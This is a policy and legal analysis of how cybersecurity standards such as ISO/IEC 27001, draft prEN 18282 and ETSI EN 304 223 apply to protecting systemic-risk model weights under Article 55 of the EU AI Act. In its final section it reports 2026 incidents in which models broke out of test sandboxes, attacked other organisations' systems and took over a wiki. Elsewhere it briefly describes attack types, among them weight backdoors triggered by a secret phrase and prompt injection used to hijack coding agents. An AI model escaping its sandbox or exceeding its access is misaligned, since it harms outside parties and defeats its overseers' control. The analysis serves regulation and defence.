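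A mandatory scope would not have changed the score of 10 for theft by an intelligence service. Changing it requires a fixed attacker class. For example, a regulator could specify that a provider may not accept the risk of theft by RAND's OC3 attackers, which include criminal syndicates and insiders, whatever score the provider's own method produces. This fits the standard quite well, because the provider already has to set criteria for accepting risk, and the regulator would set one of them.

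An auditor of management systems may not be able to judge whether a provider could stop such an attacker. A red-teaming exercise on the scale of the chosen attacker class would be a more realistic way to test this. The auditor would then check only that the exercise took place at that scale and that the provider fixed the weaknesses it revealed.

The third option is a sector supplement, an additional set of controls for one industry. ISO/IEC 27017 is the supplement for cloud services. Its 2015 edition gives cloud-specific guidance on existing controls and adds seven new ones, including one on keeping customers' virtual machines apart. OpenAI reports that it conforms to this supplement, and EY CertifyPoint (2024) certified Google's cloud platform against it. Bezombes and colleagues mention another supplement, ISO/IEC 27019, for energy utilities. A supplement for model weights could reasonably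 start with the seven objectives missing from Annex A.

A supplement would become outdated, like any list of controls, and some of the techniques it would need are still immature. It could also fail for the same reason as the certificate in the example, because a provider allowed to choose its own scope can leave out the training cluster, even if its controls elsewhere are excellent.

Under the car industry's TISAX scheme, suppliers normally use a standard assessment scope instead of setting their own. Carmakers wanted assurance that suppliers would protect confidential designs and prototypes, so the industry drew up a common catalogue of requirements based largely on ISO/IEC 27001. Assessments get stricter as the information becomes more sensitive, ranging from a self-assessment to a full on-site inspection. Suppliers share the results with several customers through a common platform, so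 they don't have to repeat the audit for each one.

In a similar scheme for AI models, the AI Office could take the carmakers' role, and the model's dangerous abilities could determine how strict the assessment is. The scheme would still need to specify a class of attacker, because TISAX grades how sensitive the information is, not how capable an attacker the supplier must be able to stop. Carmakers could also refuse to buy from a supplier without a satisfactory assessment, and the AI Office lacks that leverage. ISO/IEC 27001 is voluntary, and Article 55 does not require providers to hold a certificate. For now, the AI Office could only treat a certificate with a narrow scope as weak evidence and ask for stronger evidence.

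## The draft European AI cybersecurity standard and what it leaves out

ISO/IEC 27001 covers ordinary company security well but covers little about threats specific to AI. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, with nearly the opposite coverage. It addresses attacks that exploit the way AI works, such as corrupting the data a model learns from.

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI wrote the draft to support Article 15(5), the cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems, not Article 55, which covers systemic-risk models. But no standard exists for those models, so a provider might well offer this one as evidence of compliance, and the AI Office would need to know how far it supports that claim.

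Anyone can read the introduction, scope, contents list and most of the definitions in the May 2026 draft of CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* for free. The requirements are in the full text, which the German standards body sells from EUR 149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The contents list shows which subjects the requirements cover but not how strict they are. Standards in progress are also subject to confidentiality rules, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

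### What the Commission requested

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one that had the same scope and technical content but a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

The request covered more than the draft standard does. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal to start work, quotes the cybersecurity item from a draft of the request. That item called for measures against attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data, and against attacks that exploit weaknesses in "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning ordinary computers and networks. The proposal's scope paragraph does not mention infrastructure, and the 2026 draft standard repeats that paragraph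 almost word for word, so the committee seems to have chosen the narrower subject at the outset.

### Where the draft stands

Work on the draft standard began in October 2024, according to DIN. The draft entered its public enquiry on 7 May 2026, during which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A draft passes if enough of these bodies support it and those supporters represent enough of the population. The Serbian standards body's entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISS, 2026), lists 6 July as the closing date.

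CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard had come out by then and the others were still in development. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

A negative vote would delay the standard, but perhaps not for long. The quality management standard failed its enquiry in January 2026, both on the number of members and on the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN-CENELEC still adopted it that July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. If prEN 18282 failed and then took equally long, it would be ready in about March 2027.

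Under the exceptional measures of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC can publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, skip the usual formal vote, and defer comments to the next version. This saves months, but mistakes that commenters have already found could remain in the published text until the committee revises it.

Postponing the high-risk rules has made the standard less urgent. The lack of standards was one reason lawmakers gave for the delay, and the first of these rules now apply from December 2027. Even a standard published in March 2027 would leave companies about nine months to prepare, but the postponement gave providers of systemic-risk models no extra time.

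### How the method works

The draft's contents list sets out a sequence of steps. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might go through them like this:

1. It determines the relevant circumstances, including where the software runs and which of its assets matter for cybersecurity.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI. For example, the software retrains every month on CVs that applicants upload.
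3. It identifies threats that could exploit them, such as an applicant who uploads hundreds of doctored CVs.
4. It decides which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept.
5. It chooses measures against the relevant risks and puts them in place.
6. It tests the measures and documents each step.

The results feed into the broader risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

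Like ISO/IEC 27001, the draft leaves unclear whose losses count in the decision to accept a risk. Its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A provider of a systemic-risk model that followed the note would overlook most of the harm that Article 55 is meant to prevent.

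The measures in the fifth step address five types of attack. The table gives the draft's definitions in simpler words, with examples for a large language model.

| Type | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates training data, or data that the system looks up while running | Publishes web pages that teach the model to write unsafe code |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates the parameters, the training process or a pre-trained component | Alters the weights so that a secret phrase switches off refusals |
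| Evasion | Supplies inputs that make the system behave wrongly | Disguises a malicious program so that the model reports it as harmless |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts or infers training data, parameters or hidden instructions | Collects millions of answers to build an imitation |
| Exploiting a model flaw | Uses a weakness in the model's design, configuration or implementation | Finds a setting that lets users override the developer's instructions |

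For each type of attack, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A developer could prevent some data poisoning by accepting data only from vetted sources, and detect other cases by scanning for unusual patterns. It could respond by pausing the training run, then resolve the attack by removing the bad data and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. "Control" in the draft means limiting the consequences over time. The developer might restrict what the finished model can do without human approval, in case some poisoned data went unnoticed.

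This structure works well for attacks that change a model, because the developer can usually restore or retrain it. It works less well for theft, which is permanent, so protection against theft has to come almost entirely from prevention and very fast detection.

The testing clause has headings for red-teaming and for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. One heading covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but none covers the attacker's money, staff or skill, which RAND uses to distinguish its classes of attacker. Two companies could therefore both report passing a red-team test even if one faced a single tester for a week and the other a large team for months.

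According to its scope paragraph, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, and its testing clause has a heading for acceptance criteria. *Lost in Vagueness* criticised Article 15 for lacking such criteria. Good criteria could also help interpret "adequate" in Article 55, but only partly, because the draft's goals relate to particular vulnerabilities, whereas Article 55 concerns the overall protection of the model and its infrastructure.

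The draft also lets providers use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify it in the technical documentation. This seems looser than the Code, under which a replacement must achieve the same objective as the listed measure.

### Why stealing weights from a server falls largely outside it

The draft's introduction places conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure "outside the scope of this document". The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as any cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. This includes login checks, network monitoring, software updates and guarded data centres, which make up a large part of the Code's Appendix 4.

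The definitions make the boundary less clear. The draft's definition of "model theft" includes copying a model or its parameters "through direct access", such as by taking the weights from a server. One note classifies model theft as a confidentiality attack. But according to another note, confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which someone copying a file from a backup drive does not need.

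The mismatch could be accidental, since the committee adapted the definition of model theft from a draft international standard. On the narrower reading, the confidentiality clause covers only theft by querying the model. On the wider reading, it also covers direct copying, but most of the controls that would prevent copying are outside the standard's scope. On either reading, the provider has to find those controls in another source.

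The draft also fits other dangers in recital 115 badly. Its stated aim, taken from Article 15(5), is to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. An employee who publishes the weights does not alter the model and may not be a third party. An engineer's accidental upload of the weights is not an attack, and although it might count as a "cybersecurity incident" under the draft's definitions, it is not one of the five types for which the draft sets out measures.

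There are reasonable arguments for leaving out conventional security. Detailed standards for it already exist, and repeating them could create conflicts and make companies pay for the same audit twice. High-risk systems also include fairly modest products, and the theft of a model that ranks job applicants would mostly hurt its owner. A standard for such products can sensibly focus on whether outsiders can distort their results.

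These arguments are much weaker for a systemic-risk model, whose theft could harm the public even if the product keeps working. The exclusion also separates attacks on the AI system from attacks on its infrastructure, although attackers combine the two. According to a note in the draft, risks to an AI system can arise from weaknesses in its supporting infrastructure, so a provider may have to record a risk for which the draft contains no measure. ISO/IEC 27001 could fill part of this gap. Annex B recommends including AI in a company's information security management system, but the annex is "informative", which means a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

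The draft's legal effect would be just as narrow. For high-risk systems, a standard's citation in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity only with Articles 9 to 15, as the European Commission explained when it prepared to amend its request for standards. Annex ZA of the draft links the text to the parts of the Act it aims to cover, and the introduction names Article 15(5). The Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. A provider that fully followed prEN 18282 would therefore not be presumed to meet its duty under Article 55, even after the standard was cited.

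### A provider that follows the draft in full

Suppose a provider builds applicant-ranking software on its own systemic-risk model and follows every clause of the draft. Among other measures, the provider takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and its servers check the fingerprint every time they load the model.

In one example of model poisoning, an intruder steals an administrator's password, logs in to a storage server and alters the weights so that the software favours certain candidates. The provider deals with this well. The servers reject the altered file because its fingerprint no longer matches, and the provider restores a clean copy.

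If the intruder uses the same password to copy the weights without changing the original, the fingerprint still matches, the rankings stay the same, and every test of the software gives the same result as before. The provider can truthfully report that it followed the draft even though someone else has its model.

To demonstrate adequate protection under Article 55, the provider would still have to show:

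- which attackers its security can stop, including insiders, and why that is enough for a model with these abilities
- where all the copies of the weights are, including those that the ranking software never uses
- how it controls access to the servers, networks and buildings that hold them, including any that it rents
- how it protects the weights and their encryption keys, both in storage and while the model is running
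- how it would prevent or quickly notice a large transfer of data, whether an outsider, an employee or an AI agent started it
- what happened when a capable team tried to copy the weights, as distinct from trying to manipulate the model's answers
- how it counted harm to the public when it decided which risks to accept

Following the draft would give the provider useful evidence on a different part of its duty, preventing tampering. Article 55 requires the provider to protect the model, and a secretly altered model is not well protected, even if nobody has copied it.

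### What could be carried over

The draft's poisoning controls are the most obvious part to reuse. RAND's security levels do not cover sabotage, and the Code has little on poisoning beyond checking training data for signs of tampering. The draft has ten headings on data and model poisoning, plus one on testing resistance to poisoning. Its definition of model poisoning also includes manipulation of the training process, so it covers an insider who changes the training code as well as an outsider who plants bad data.

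Another useful definition is "model deserialization attack". Some model files can contain hidden code that runs when a computer loads them. If a researcher downloads such a file and opens it on a machine with access to the company's weights, the code could send the weights to an attacker. An AI-specific attack can thus be the first step in an ordinary theft, so a provider should check outside model files before loading them, whichever instrument it follows.

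The heading on confidentiality testing suggests a way to handle extraction, where an attacker builds an imitation of a model from its answers. A provider might limit each account to 100,000 answers a month, so that collecting ten million in a month takes 100 accounts. That figure alone does not show whether the limit works. To test it, a team would open accounts under the real rules, collect as many answers as it could before being noticed, and train a model on them. The provider would then learn how much of its model's dangerous abilities the imitation had acquired, which would also help it with its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

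The draft has a separate clause on threats to generative AI, including large language models, which fits on a single page in DIN's edition. The draft's definitions also cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model later reads. This threat matters for systemic-risk models because attackers could use it to hijack a coding agent inside an AI company. A version of the standard for Article 55 would have to consider what the hijacked agent can access, as well as what it writes.

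The Act does not define "the model" for security purposes. Annex D, a list of AI-specific assets, could help fill that gap. The annex is normative, so anyone claiming to conform to the standard has to follow it. A shared list would make it harder for a provider to leave an inconvenient item out of its assessment. For Article 55, the list would need to include checkpoints, compressed versions and backups, and link each entry to the Code's registry of copies.

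Some of the draft's method would not transfer easily to general-purpose models, because it ties the assessment of security to a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A tester can list most of the ways someone might want to distort the results of software that only ranks applicants, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has never considered. Its provider would do better to start from the model's most dangerous abilities and work out who would want to steal or sabotage it.

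Providers can use these parts without waiting for a new standard. The draft's introduction allows companies to apply it to systems outside the high-risk category, and signatories of the Code could adopt its poisoning controls alongside Appendix 4. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the AI Office could also cite it as evidence of the state of the art, which the Code's recitals often treat as the minimum for an appropriate measure. A provider that had done much less against poisoning than the maker of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, would then need to explain why.

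## ETSI and ENISA baselines for securing AI

CEN and CENELEC have yet to finish prEN 18282, but ETSI has already published a European standard on AI security, which it adopted in December 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also published guidance on AI security. Both bodies wrote for organisations of every kind, so their documents set out baseline precautions that anyone who builds or runs AI should take.

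A baseline could become a legal minimum under Article 55. The AI Office would then treat protection below it as inadequate, but a provider that exceeded it might still need to do more.

### A European standard, but not a harmonised one

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow it.

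EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with Article 55. The EU asked CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for the AI Act. In a report comparing its work with the Act, ETSI (2025) notes that its committee on AI security had not started any work to fulfil that request. The Estonian standards body EVS also lists no directive or regulation for the standard in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

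ETSI's *A world first* (2026) claims only that the standard is "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC could cite ETSI's documents in their own standards, which would give parts of the text some indirect legal effect.

### From a British code to a European standard

The text began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan and 83% to 90% supported each principle. The government always intended to take the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

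ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It contains 72 trackable items (ETSI, 2025). A guide with examples followed in May. ETSI then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries and upgraded the specification to a European standard.

Only one of the 72 provisions mentions model weights. Under that provision, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights "could be confidential". The British code has the same wording, so the European process widened the provision's acceptance without adding detail.

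### What the 72 provisions require

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow the standard. The 13 principles cover five phases of an AI system's life, and 49 of the 72 provisions contain a "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
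| Design | 4 | 26 | 18 | Give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5 | 31 | 22 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets |
| Deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | Tell users about security-relevant updates |
| Maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | Log system and user actions |
| End of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | Securely delete data when retiring a model |

The standard recommends, but does not require, several precautions that matter a great deal against theft. Operators must keep logs, but analysing them for security breaches is only recommended, so a company could comply even if its logs recorded a theft that nobody noticed. Developers must test released models as part of a security assessment, but using independent testers is only a recommendation. The standard also only recommends making sure that contracts with cloud companies support the other requirements.

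The standard assigns its provisions to roles, such as developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who run it. One company can hold several roles. A provider that trains a model and serves it to customers is both a developer and a system operator, so it must meet the logging requirement, which applies only to system operators.

### How the standard fares against a determined thief

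Suppose a criminal group with the resources of RAND's OC3 class (ten professionals, several months and $1 million) has obtained an engineer's password and wants to copy a model's weights. A provider that follows EN 304 223 is harder to steal from than one that has taken no precautions. Its inventory should reveal forgotten copies. It must review its access controls and separate the environments where staff develop and tune models from its other systems, giving each user only the access they need. The password of an engineer who works on the customer website should therefore not give access to the training cluster.

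The provision on permissions applies whenever an AI system interacts with other systems, including internal ones, so it also covers a danger that Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 does not cover. A provider that gave its coding agent access to the weights without good reason would breach the provision. An attacker who hijacked a properly restricted agent would gain much less than from one with needless access.

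But the provisions do not mention encrypting weights, protecting encryption keys, checking the backgrounds of staff or requiring two people to approve an export. The principle "Secure the infrastructure" covers access controls, customer interfaces, separate environments and incident plans, but not buildings or hardware. Article 55 expressly requires protection of the physical infrastructure, so a provider would need another source for that part of its duty. A RAND catalogue of controls is more specific about weights, with separate entries for securely configuring the systems that generate and store weights and for keeping a central inventory of models in use.

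EN 304 223 also doesn't specify which attackers to defend against. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats, but its examples are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data from a model, and don't include copying a file from a server. Operators then choose controls by weighing cost and other considerations "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company willing to accept a high risk of theft can justify weaker controls. The group with the stolen password might therefore face strong defences at one provider and weak ones at another, even if both followed the standard.

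### One provision, from its text to the evidence

An assessor could tell that the provision on weights applies to a closed model, because the model's weights are confidential, and that it is a requirement, because it uses "shall". The assessor would find it harder to judge what is "proportionate", because the standard does not define the word.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) illustrates each provision with examples for four kinds of organisation: a business with a chatbot, a mid-size software company with a fraud detector, a company selling access to its own large language model, and a small organisation releasing an open one. For model weights, the guide refers back to its advice on sensitive data, which is to use encryption, access control and monitoring. A provider could give evidence of each of these measures.

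| Measure in the guide | Evidence the provider could show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Settings for every location in the inventory; an assessor's failed attempt to read a file without the key | Who can obtain the keys |
| Access only for essential staff and approved automated processes | A list of accounts, the reason for each and recent approvals | How many people are too many, and whether one can act alone |
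| Automatic alerts for unusual access | The alert rules; the result of a test in which staff copy a dummy file | Whether anyone would react before a real copy was complete |

A provider can show that its security measures are in place and still fail to catch a theft in time. Suppose the weights are encrypted, 300 employees have approved access, and a security team reads the alerts every morning. If the weights are an 800-gigabyte file, copying them over a fast connection takes about 11 minutes, so a thief who started in the evening would finish long before anyone read the alert.

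The number of people with access also affects the risk. If each of the 300 had a one in 1,000 chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such event would be about 26%. With 30 people, it would be about 3%. These figures are invented and assume the events are independent, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of people with access, which neither the standard nor the guide gives.

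An assessor who considered only the provider's commercial losses might call this arrangement proportionate, while one who considered harm to the public might not, and nothing in the standard would settle the disagreement. If the provider instead had to withstand an OC3 attacker, which includes insiders, the assessor could check whether one bribed employee could export the weights without help, and fail the provider if so.

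Other provisions are easier to test, such as the one requiring a company to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Many fall in between. For example, the standard requires controls against attacks through a customer interface and suggests limits on access rates, but the guide's example for a large language model is "X requests per minute per user", which leaves the number to the company.

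The guide does not cover how to verify conformity. ETSI was still developing a separate specification for that, TS 104 216, in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A test method would make results more consistent, but it would not by itself determine what is proportionate. Assessors also need suitable skills, and in their 2023 study for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues found a lack of standards on the competence and tools of AI assessors.

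### ENISA's three layers

ENISA's guidance has less formal weight than a European standard. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for ENISA at the Commission's request, collected existing good practice to help organisations until AI standards were ready. It is for information only. The AI Office could cite it as evidence of what European experts considered good practice in 2023, but could not fine a provider for not following it.

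The framework has three layers:

1. Cybersecurity foundations: the ordinary protection of the computers, networks and buildings that host AI.
2. AI-specific practices: measures against threats such as poisoned data, throughout the system's life.
3. Sector-specific practices: further measures for industries such as energy, health and car manufacturing.

The order reflects the main recommendation to add AI security to a company's existing security rather than replace it. This is sound advice for protecting weights, because someone who copies them from a server may not need to exploit anything specific to AI. The foundation layer starts with physical assets and applies whether a company owns its infrastructure or uses someone else's. It also includes accidental threats, such as configuration mistakes, so it covers the leaks mentioned in recital 115 as well as deliberate attacks. In these respects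 it fits Article 55 better than ETSI's standard does, and better than prEN 18282, which excludes conventional security.

However, the framework refers organisations to other documents and practices and sets no requirements that a provider can pass or fail. Polemi and Praça worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which focused on high-risk systems, so they did not write with Article 55 in mind. They designed the framework to expand, and practices specific to developers of the most capable models would fit naturally in the third layer. ENISA could start by adding practices for protecting weights while a model is running.

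Bezombes and colleagues identify the relevant threat, "model disclosure", more directly than ETSI's examples do. They define it as a leak of the model's parameter values and give human error and a third party with weak security as possible causes. They also point out that companies comply with ISO/IEC 27001 as organisations rather than for each system. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, applies to AI systems and models, so a provider could use ISO/IEC 27001 to organise its security and EN 304 223 to check what it has done for each model.

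### The case for a floor

A floor would be most useful for providers that have not signed the Code, because many of the Code's objectives are already stricter than ETSI's provisions. A non-signatory would struggle to argue that precautions recommended in Europe for a shop's chatbot are excessive for a systemic-risk model. For example, a provider without an inventory of its assets could not credibly claim to protect every copy of its weights. The AI Office could say so without deciding which attackers the provider should be able to stop.

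EN 304 223 is free to download, unlike the full draft of prEN 18282. ETSI has mapped its requirements to US and Singaporean guidance, so providers outside Europe can reuse some of their existing work. The standard also adds useful detail on sabotage by requiring developers to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it, which helps them trace the source if the data turns out to be poisoned.

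ETSI has previously written a baseline with a test method, for internet-connected consumer devices. That standard aims to stop "elementary attacks", such as guessing an easy password, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. A companion specification sets out how assessors should test devices against it, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office considers the results comparable. Because the standard states its limited aim, nobody should mistake a pass for protection against a skilled intruder. EN 304 223 would be safer to use as a floor if it stated as explicitly which attacks it is meant to stop.

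### Why the floor is too low for the most capable models

A baseline for all AI has to be affordable for the smallest organisations that use it. ETSI's guide is meant for small companies, charities and local authorities as well as large enterprises. It gives a company selling its own large language model essentially the same advice on access control and monitoring as a mid-size company with a fraud detector. That may be reasonable for a baseline, but stealing a systemic-risk model could do far more harm than stealing a fraud detector.

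A fair reading of "proportionate" is that more dangerous models need stronger protection. The same sentence could then require modest controls from a charity and exceptional ones from a leading developer, so the standard does not allow weak protection for dangerous models. But "proportionate" is no more precise than "adequate", so it does not help the AI Office specify what protection is required.

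Making the baseline in its present form a harmonised standard for Article 55 would be a mistake. The AI Office would then have to show why three ordinary measures were not enough for a model that foreign intelligence services want to steal. In practice, it could not easily demand more than the baseline, which is intended as a minimum. It would be better to leave the standard without that status and state in guidance that failing its requirements counts against a provider, but meeting them does not establish that the provider's protection is adequate.

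## Security duties from the first checkpoint to release or deletion

A model's weights exist for months before the public can use the model, and they often stay on the provider's drives long after a newer model replaces it. Someone can steal them at any point in that time, so the provider needs to know when its duty to protect them begins and ends, as well as how strong the protection must be.

Article 55 of the Act sets neither a start nor an end for the security duties, but the Code is clearer. Its security commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and its first recital includes development before a model reaches the market, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text. The commitment ends when the weights are published or securely deleted, and it does not cover a model weaker than an open-weight one.

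### One model, stage by stage

In this example, the provider of the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has signed the Code. It trains the model for 100 days from 1 September 2025 and starts selling access on 2 March 2026.

| Stage | What is exposed | Who might reach it | What applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, from 1 September 2025 | Weights in the cluster's memory, training code, data | Cluster staff, intruders, coding agents | Notice to the Commission; the Code's network and access controls |
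| Checkpoints, September to December | Up to 100 saved copies | Anyone with access to the storage | The Code's registry and encryption |
| Internal use, from January 2026 | Weights, and the tools the model can use | Employees, hijackers, the model itself | The Code's insider controls; lawyers disagree about the Act |
| Outside testing, February | Versions with few safeguards | Evaluators, and anyone who breaks into their systems | The Code's background checks and its security rules for evaluators |
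| Release through an interface, 2 March | Copies on every server that answers customers | Intruders and employees; customers see only answers | Article 55 and the Code |
| Copies at partners, from May | Copies on other companies' machines | The partners' staff as well | The provider's duty continues |
| Open release, if it happens | Every number in the published version | Everyone | Article 55; the Code's security commitment ends for that version |
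| Deletion, if it happens | Nothing, if no copy survives | Nobody | The duty to protect the weights ends |

A model's life cycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted by PPC Land. The systemic-risk duties can begin later. If the Commission rejects a provider's argument against the classification, they apply from the moment the model meets the computation threshold, according to the Commission's general FAQ. The example model passes that threshold of 10^25 operations on 28 September, after about 28% of its training and five months before release.

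Developers save checkpoints so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A provider that saves one a day and keeps them all has 100 copies after 100 days, and the last ten differ very little in ability. Protecting the final file therefore does little good if the previous day's checkpoint sits in ordinary storage.

The Code's exemption is based on a comparison of single model versions, so an early checkpoint that is weaker than the best open-weight model is arguably exempt. That is reasonable for the file itself, but an intruder who enters the cluster during the exempt period can wait there for a better checkpoint. The controls therefore have to be in place before the first checkpoint that needs them. A half-trained model also scores worse on tests than it would after further training, which a thief could supply. A fair comparison would measure what a capable thief could get out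 of the checkpoint.

Internal use often starts well before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use six months before the public. Anthropic used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while it was still training the model. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The weights most worth stealing may therefore belong to an unreleased model.

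Outside testers then evaluate the model. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so testing of the example model could run from 2 to 27 February. Where appropriate, testers get access to both internal signals that customers don't see and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is the most dangerous one to lose. The Code requires providers to take account of the added security risk, and outside evaluators must have appropriate information security.

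The Code's controls for "unreleased model parameters" still apply after a provider releases a model through an interface, because this does not make the weights public. The provider then has many more copies to protect, such as 500 working copies if it needs 500 servers to answer its customers.

### When models under test reached other organisations

In the summer of 2026, two developers lost control of models during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and a more powerful unreleased model. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, they were looking for the answers to a security test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls the incident the first documented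 case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

In another case, which emerged in September, OpenAI agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the EU, but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. The date matters because the incident took place in the spring, and the Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that its model was involved.

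The AI Office sent information requests to developers, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

The events the companies disclosed harmed outside organisations and did not involve the theft of weights, so the duties to mitigate systemic risk and report serious incidents fit them better than the cybersecurity duty does. They are still evidence about security, because a model that can leave its sandbox to attack a website might also be able to send out its own weights.

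The incidents also affect which attackers other providers should expect when they write their Security Goals. After July 2026, a provider can no longer easily argue that it did not expect an attack by a competitor's escaped model.

### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on three of its definitions, which Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, connects. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. A company that only tests a model internally seems to fall outside all three definitions.

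Article 2(8) supports the same conclusion, because it excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release.

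The argument for coverage starts from what companies do with unreleased models. Pistillo's version has three steps:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools and permissions, so the company builds it into an AI system, such as a coding agent.
2. The company puts that system into service when its own staff start using it.
3. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

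Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be strange, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable general-purpose ones. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

The best reply also comes from recital 97, under which the duties should not apply to a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential for a product or service offered to others and do not affect people's rights. The Court of Justice also held, in the Swedish case on preambles, that a recital cannot override an article. That weakens Pistillo's third step and, equally, any argument that recital 115, which refers to the entire life cycle, extends the duty to unreleased models by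 itself.

Whether an unreleased model is covered probably depends on how the company uses it. The case for coverage is good if a coding agent writes much of the software behind a commercial chatbot, because the company is then using the agent for something essential to a service. The case is much weaker if the company only tests the model in an isolated environment. A separate exception applies to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads it narrowly. It might exempt a small model that researchers train to study how such models compute, but not one that helps to build the next product.

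The OpenAI case is difficult because the two models may have had different legal positions. Faegre Drinker's description implies that Sol was already public, and if so, the duties applied to it either way. But MLex (2026) describes the models as unreleased. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

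The Commission has not settled whether internal testing counts as placing a model on the market. Under its general FAQ, a model counts as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission told MLex that internal use such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic "might" qualify, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover models that escape from tests.

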